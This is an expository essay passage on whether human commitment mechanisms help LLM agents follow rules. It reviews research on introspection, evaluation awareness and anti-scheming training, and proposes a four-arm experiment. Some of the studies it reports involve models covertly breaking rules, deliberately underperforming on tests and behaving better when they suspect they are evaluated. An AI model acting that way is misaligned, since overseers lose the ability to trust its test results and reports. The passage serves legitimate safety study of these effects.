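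As with agents' promises, a high compliance rate does not show that an instruction changed anything. An agent may name variables in the programming language's usual style with or without an instruction to do so. An instruction followed only 30 percent of the time could be more useful if the agent would never have done the act unprompted. Developers may also write instructions mainly about things agents have gotten wrong, which would make instructions look less effective than they are.

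Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed what an agent would have done without a given instruction. They describe a controlled study by Gloaguen and colleagues that comes closer by comparing how well agents fixed software problems with and without instruction files. Files written by developers slightly raised the success rate and files written by language models slightly lowered it, while costs rose by about 20 percent. Agents also used tools named in a file far more often than other tools. But a file contains many instructions, and some may help while others do harm. A developer could learn what a single instruction does by comparing runs with and without it.

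## Which mechanisms could carry over to agents

Comparing runs with and without a line of text shows whether the line changes what an agent does. It doesn't show why, and the cause determines when the effect will end. A person who wants to keep her word doesn't need a written copy of it in front of her, but an agent may. Each human mechanism depends on some feature of the person, so we can ask whether an agent has that feature or whether a developer could add it.

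### A rule and its trigger

An if-then plan depends on a memory that ties a situation to a response and, in Gollwitzer's theory, on a goal that the person still has. An agent with the rule "If a purchase exceeds $1,000, choose a certified supplier" in its context has a rough counterpart to the memory. Most language models use a process called attention, which compares the token the model is working on with the earlier tokens and takes the most information from those that match best. In simplified form, the weight on an earlier token *j* is

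weight of *j* = exp(score of *j*) / (sum of exp(score) over all earlier tokens)

where the score measures how well the two match. Suppose the rule is a single token with a score of 7, and every other token has a score of 0. With 1,000 other tokens in the context, the rule gets 52 percent of the weight. With 100,000, it gets 1 percent. If the rule names its trigger in the same words as the purchase order, and this raises the score to 10, its share in the long context rises to 18 percent.

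A real model makes many such comparisons at once, and developers train it to handle long texts, so these numbers only illustrate how a rule could lose influence in a long context and why naming the trigger might help. The evidence fits this explanation loosely. In Mittal's formatting experiment, models broke a rule more often when the prompt also contained arithmetic problems, and rarely when the rule was set apart and followed by a reminder. In the trading task, newer models detected that the firm had reached the size at which their goal changed. Some still failed to sell the old stocks, so identifying the right rule does not guarantee following it.

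An agent's counterpart to a human plan differs from it in two ways. The agent doesn't have to form the plan itself, because it can retrieve a developer's rule from the context just as it would retrieve its own. Its response also depends less reliably on whether the goal is still current. A human plan should lapse with its goal, but in the study of workplace promises, Qwen3.5-9B often carried out a request that had been cancelled.

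Agents can therefore probably retrieve a rule when its trigger appears, as long as the rule is still in the context. No one has yet tested whether the if-then form makes this more reliable.

### Consistency as prediction

People may act consistently because contradiction is unpleasant, but a language model needs no such motive. For an agent that has made a statement, the probability of its next action is

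P(action | context, statement)

where "context" means everything else the model can read. The statement has an effect if this differs from P(action | context), the probability without it.

The two will often differ because models learn from text in which later passages usually fit earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose that what the agent has read so far fits two kinds of transcript equally well. In careful transcripts the agent follows a certain rule 95 percent of the time, and in careless ones 60 percent. Without a statement, the chance that it follows the rule is

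0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.78.

Now suppose the agent has written "I will check each file before changing it", a sentence that appears in 80 percent of careful transcripts and 40 percent of careless ones. The chance that this is a careful transcript rises to

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.67,

and the chance that the agent follows the rule rises to 0.83.

The same calculation applies to a bad statement. In this example, the agent has written "I will skip the checks to save time", which appears in 10 percent of careful transcripts and 40 percent of careless ones. The chance that the transcript is careful falls to 0.20, and the chance that the agent follows the rule falls to 0.67. Neither result depends on discomfort, and the calculation does not favor good statements over bad ones.

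The example also implies that a statement has no effect if it is equally common in both kinds of transcript. That may be a problem when every agent promises compliance, as in the experiments on regulated domains. A statement that an agent could easily have omitted would be more informative, which might also be why free choice strengthened the effect of GPT-4o's essays in Lehr and colleagues' experiment.

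The formula is hardly disputed, since it means only that a model's output depends on the text it reads. The explanation about careful and careless transcripts is more speculative, because developers train models further after they have learned to predict text, partly by rewarding useful results, and an agent may simply copy words from its plan or use it as a checklist. But these processes also work without discomfort and can also preserve a mistake.

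A model is more likely to abandon a wrong statement when it can easily recognize the error. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then sometimes replaced its answer in the conversation with the wrong one. The model abandoned 74.5 percent of these planted errors, compared with 8.8 percent of its own correct answers. It evidently reread the question instead of just copying the visible answer. Still, it kept about a quarter of the planted errors, even though the task was so easy that it almost never made an error itself.

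An agent that has misdiagnosed a software bug can't check its diagnosis so easily. Mehta and Datta compared agents' internal states across repeated runs of the same question and found them about as similar when the runs consistently reached a wrong answer as when they reached the right one. This suggests that agents can settle on a mistake as firmly as on a correct answer.

The question-behavior effect might carry over to agents in a similar form, since asking an agent about recycling adds words about recycling to its context. But the human trials are little help in predicting how large the effect would be in an agent.

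### Whether its own words matter

The conditional-probability account leaves open whether a model should treat its own statement differently from the same statement by somebody else. People often fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and some of those reasons fitted only the face they had been handed.

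Anthropic tried something similar with its Claude models in the 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to reply with a random word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that it was an accident. The researchers then added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier text, as though it had already been thinking of bread. With this change, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern only after the forced reply did not have a similar effect.

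The models' invented reasons resemble those in the choice-blindness experiment, but the models usually rejected the swapped reply until the researchers also changed the models' internal activity. This does not mean they are better than people at detecting a swap, because a random word after an unrelated sentence is much more conspicuous than one unfamiliar face in place of another. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The researchers describe the models' awareness of their internal states as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

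Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested less conspicuous swaps in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted arguments for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation. When asked whether it had written everything on its side, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never denied writing text that was its own. The human detection rate falls within that range, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. With the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 identified 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning, so a low rate can result from the prompt rather than an inability to detect the insertions.

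Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. It did so 28 percent of the time when the insertion was a complete earlier answer. The model therefore did not always stick to an earlier statement labeled as its own when that statement conflicted with what it would normally say. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, and that an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it.

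A standard language model has no internal record of whether it wrote the words in its context. It computes its internal values for each token from that token and the ones before it, so the same words after the same beginning produce the same values, apart from rounding, whether the model generated them or software pasted them in. A person who makes a promise may remember making it, but a model's own words can differ from supplied words only in how the context labels them and how well they fit what the model would have written.

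Gemma 3 12B kept an answer more often when the prompt presented it as the model's own than when it presented it as another model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), averaged 64.5 percent across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3 percent, to about 7 percent. The models could evidently recognize most of these errors, so their apparent commitment to an earlier statement may only be a tendency to continue without checking.

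There is also evidence that fit matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Five models each read their own answers to 20 prompts and the other models' answers to the same prompts. Each model had the lowest entropy when reading its own. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The difference was also almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

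Lower entropy means the continuation is more predictable, but it doesn't show that the continuation will follow a rule. Entropy may also be lower because a model's own writing contains few words to which the model assigns low probability. If so, someone else's text in the same style might have much the same effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own writing alternates with web pages and tool results.

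When a model reports that text is not its own, researchers disagree about what the report means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether models that detect an intervention represent their own internal states or merely notice an irregularity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that the ability to detect such interventions comes largely from post-training. Whether an agent represents its own states or only notices an irregularity, it could treat a rule it was given differently from one of its own.

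Formatting can also mislead models about authorship. In longer agent transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 sometimes judged authorship by hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to label a successful attempt at a programming task as their own than a failed one, but Claude Opus 4.6 labeled most of its own successful attempts as not its own.

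Some models fairly clearly respond to cues about authorship. But the experiments mostly concern answers, errors and preferences rather than rules for later actions, so they are much weaker evidence that an agent will follow a rule more reliably after writing it.

### Guilt and discomfort

Dissonance theory and guilt aversion both require a person who feels bad, and the behavior of current models can't establish whether they feel anything similar. An agent could keep a promise, apologize for breaking it or change its stated opinion because those are likely continuations of the text, whether or not it feels anything. That possibility doesn't prove that models feel nothing. Asking a model how it feels adds little evidence, because models can invent reasons for choosing a word they didn't choose.

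A narrower question is whether models have an internal state that functions like discomfort. Such a state would arise when an action conflicts with an earlier statement, whatever the subject, and weakening it would make the model more likely to contradict itself. Researchers could look for this state, since they can already strengthen or weaken patterns of activity inside a model. None of the experiments described here has done so, so even this narrower question remains open.

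Moral licensing and the self-concept version of dissonance are equally uncertain, because both require a view of oneself that a good or bad act can change. Developers train assistants to behave like a particular character, and a model may represent that character's traits. But nobody has shown that writing a virtuous statement raises a model's opinion of itself, or that it makes a later violation more likely. A model might also reproduce moral licensing simply because people often write about it.

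### Being watched

Self-presentation depends on an audience whose opinion matters. By default, an agent has no reputation to protect, because an operator's opinion of it doesn't carry over to the next session. Developers can give an agent a reputation by storing its record and showing that record to the agents or people who deal with it later. The repeated games already gave agents ratings of one another, but some agents broke fewer promises only by announcing the selfish choice.

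Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows whether models behave differently when they believe someone is checking. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game in which agents put themselves at some disadvantage if they avoid running over animals. The researchers told some agents that this was an evaluation and that their actions were being recorded. Claude Sonnet's rate of killing animals fell from 19 to 10 percent, while Claude Haiku's did not change significantly. When the instructions listed the treatment of animals as part of the score, both models' rates fell below 1 percent.

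The second result is easy to explain without a concern for reputation, because the instructions now told the agents what they should do well. The first result is closer to an effect of being watched. But the word "evaluation" may also have led the agents to suspect that the task had a hidden moral dimension, and the two models responded differently. Agents that described the task as a game or simulation without being told it was one spared animals about as often as the others.

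Other studies also have mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and the models' behavior shifted in different directions depending on the model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

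Researchers can't measure this awareness just by reading what models write. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. Given one of each, their measure scored the test question higher more than 70 percent of the time in every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model recognized a test. The internal measure was also poor at predicting which answers would show such signs. It may partly detect the style of exam questions rather than a belief about being tested, since real users seldom write that way.

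Some models change their behavior when told they are being evaluated, but the effect is inconsistent. A model could have learned that evaluators prefer certain answers the same way it learned any other pattern, so the effect is not yet evidence that an agent cares what people think of it.

### Memory and rehearsal

A person may keep a promise she made last month because she remembers it. Developers can easily substitute for that memory by saving an agent's promise to a file, but the agent has no independent recollection to check the file against. If somebody edits the file, the agent reads a promise it never made, much as Johansson's participants received a photograph they had not chosen.

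People can also strengthen a plan by rehearsing it. Repeating a rule in an agent's context has no such lasting effect. The nearest counterpart is training, in which a developer changes the weights so that certain responses become more likely in all later sessions.

Two similarly named methods show the difference. *Reflect* (2026) has a model read a set of principles, draft an answer, evaluate and criticize the draft, and revise it, all without changing its weights. The researchers report that this makes answers conform better to the principles, including some quite different from those emphasized in the model's training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains models to check a draft against principles. Each training prompt comes with a random selection of principles from a large pool, so the model can't succeed by memorizing one fixed list. The researchers then test the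 model on principles it did not see in training. A model trained this way still needs a developer to supply the principles, but it has practiced applying them.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published the best-known test of such training on misbehavior. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about written principles against covert action and deception before acting. They then measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in situations unlike those used in training. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

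This change is far larger than any produced by prompting for a commitment in the experiments described earlier. However, the trained models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers inserted such remarks and more frequent when they removed them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognized the tests.

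An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the trained model recognizes a test in 80 percent of runs and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 2 percent of the others. Its overall rate is

0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004,

or 0.4 percent, the figure for o3. In real use, where it never thinks it is in a test, its rate would be 2 percent, five times as high as the test indicated. That would still be well below 13 percent, but the original model may also have behaved better when it recognized a test, so its rate in real use could have been higher too.

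A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the written principles from that of further training on similar situations. Training can change how a model behaves across sessions, but the developer chooses what the model practices, so such a change is weak evidence that stating an intention will make an agent follow it.

### A test with four arms

An experiment could test whether stating principles helps an agent follow them, and whether it matters who writes them. It would randomly assign runs to four arms: no statement, neutral filler, principles supplied by the operator, and the same principles written by the agent. In all four arms, the agent's original instructions should include the rule being tested. Otherwise the principles might help only because the agent learns the rule from them.

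To keep the text the same in the last two arms, the researchers could proceed in this order:

1. They ask the agent in one run to write down the principles it will follow, just before its first action, and save the text.
2. They give the saved text to another run of the same scenario, at the same point, as a message from the operator.
3. They give a third run a neutral passage with the same number of tokens, and a fourth run nothing.
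4. They count violations from the record of what each agent did, including runs in which the agent refused to write principles or wrote useless ones.

The last step preserves the random assignment. Dropping the runs with poor statements would repeat the mistake of question-behavior studies that counted only the people who returned the questionnaire.

| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
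|---|---|---|
| Filler against no statement | The presence of extra text | The effect of length and interruption |
| Supplied principles against filler | What the text says | The effect of reading the principles again |
| Agent-written against supplied principles | The request to write, and whose turn contains the text | The effect of presenting the principles as the agent's own |
| Agent-written principles against no statement | All of the above | The total effect of the practice |

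A developer deciding whether to adopt the practice mainly needs the last comparison. The third comparison tests for a counterpart to human commitment. It can't completely isolate authorship, because asking the agent to write principles differs from announcing them to it. Pasting the saved text into the agent's own turn after the same request wouldn't help, because the model would be reading exactly what it reads in the agent-written arm. A fifth arm could instead put another model's version of the principles in the agent's turn, to test whether the agent responds only to the text being labeled as its own or also to how well the text fits its own writing.

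Mehta and Datta's experiment included the first two arms and a prompt to commit to a strategy, but no arm in which the agent read the same strategy from somebody else.

Test awareness could distort the second comparison. A list of principles may make a scenario look like a test of ethics, while neutral filler would not, and the agents might behave better because they suspect a test. Asking them afterwards whether they suspected one would miss many cases if, like the models that Heidari and colleagues studied, they rarely put the suspicion into words. One remedy is to tell the agents in every arm that someone will review their actions. Another is to use ordinary tasks, such as software changes from real projects, in which the rule is one detail among many.

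The number of runs depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. To compare violation rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power, each arm needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent runs. For a fall from 30 to 20 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 per arm. A stricter threshold to allow for three comparisons would raise it to about 390.

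Having an agent write its own principles may well have a smaller effect than giving it principles at all. If supplied principles reduced violations to 20 percent and agent-written ones reduced them to 17 percent, a study would need about 2,600 runs per arm to detect the difference. A study with 290 runs per arm could easily detect the benefit of having principles but miss the added benefit of the agent writing them.

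Runs that share a scenario also provide less information than independent ones, because an agent that breaks the rule once in a difficult scenario will probably do so again. If each arm had its own scenarios, with *m* runs of each and a correlation of *r* between runs of the same scenario, the researchers would need 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many runs. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 290 runs become about 550. Using the same scenarios in all four arms recovers some of the loss, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. If the principles work in some scenarios and backfire in others, using the same scenarios does not help, and the researchers need more scenarios rather than more runs of each.
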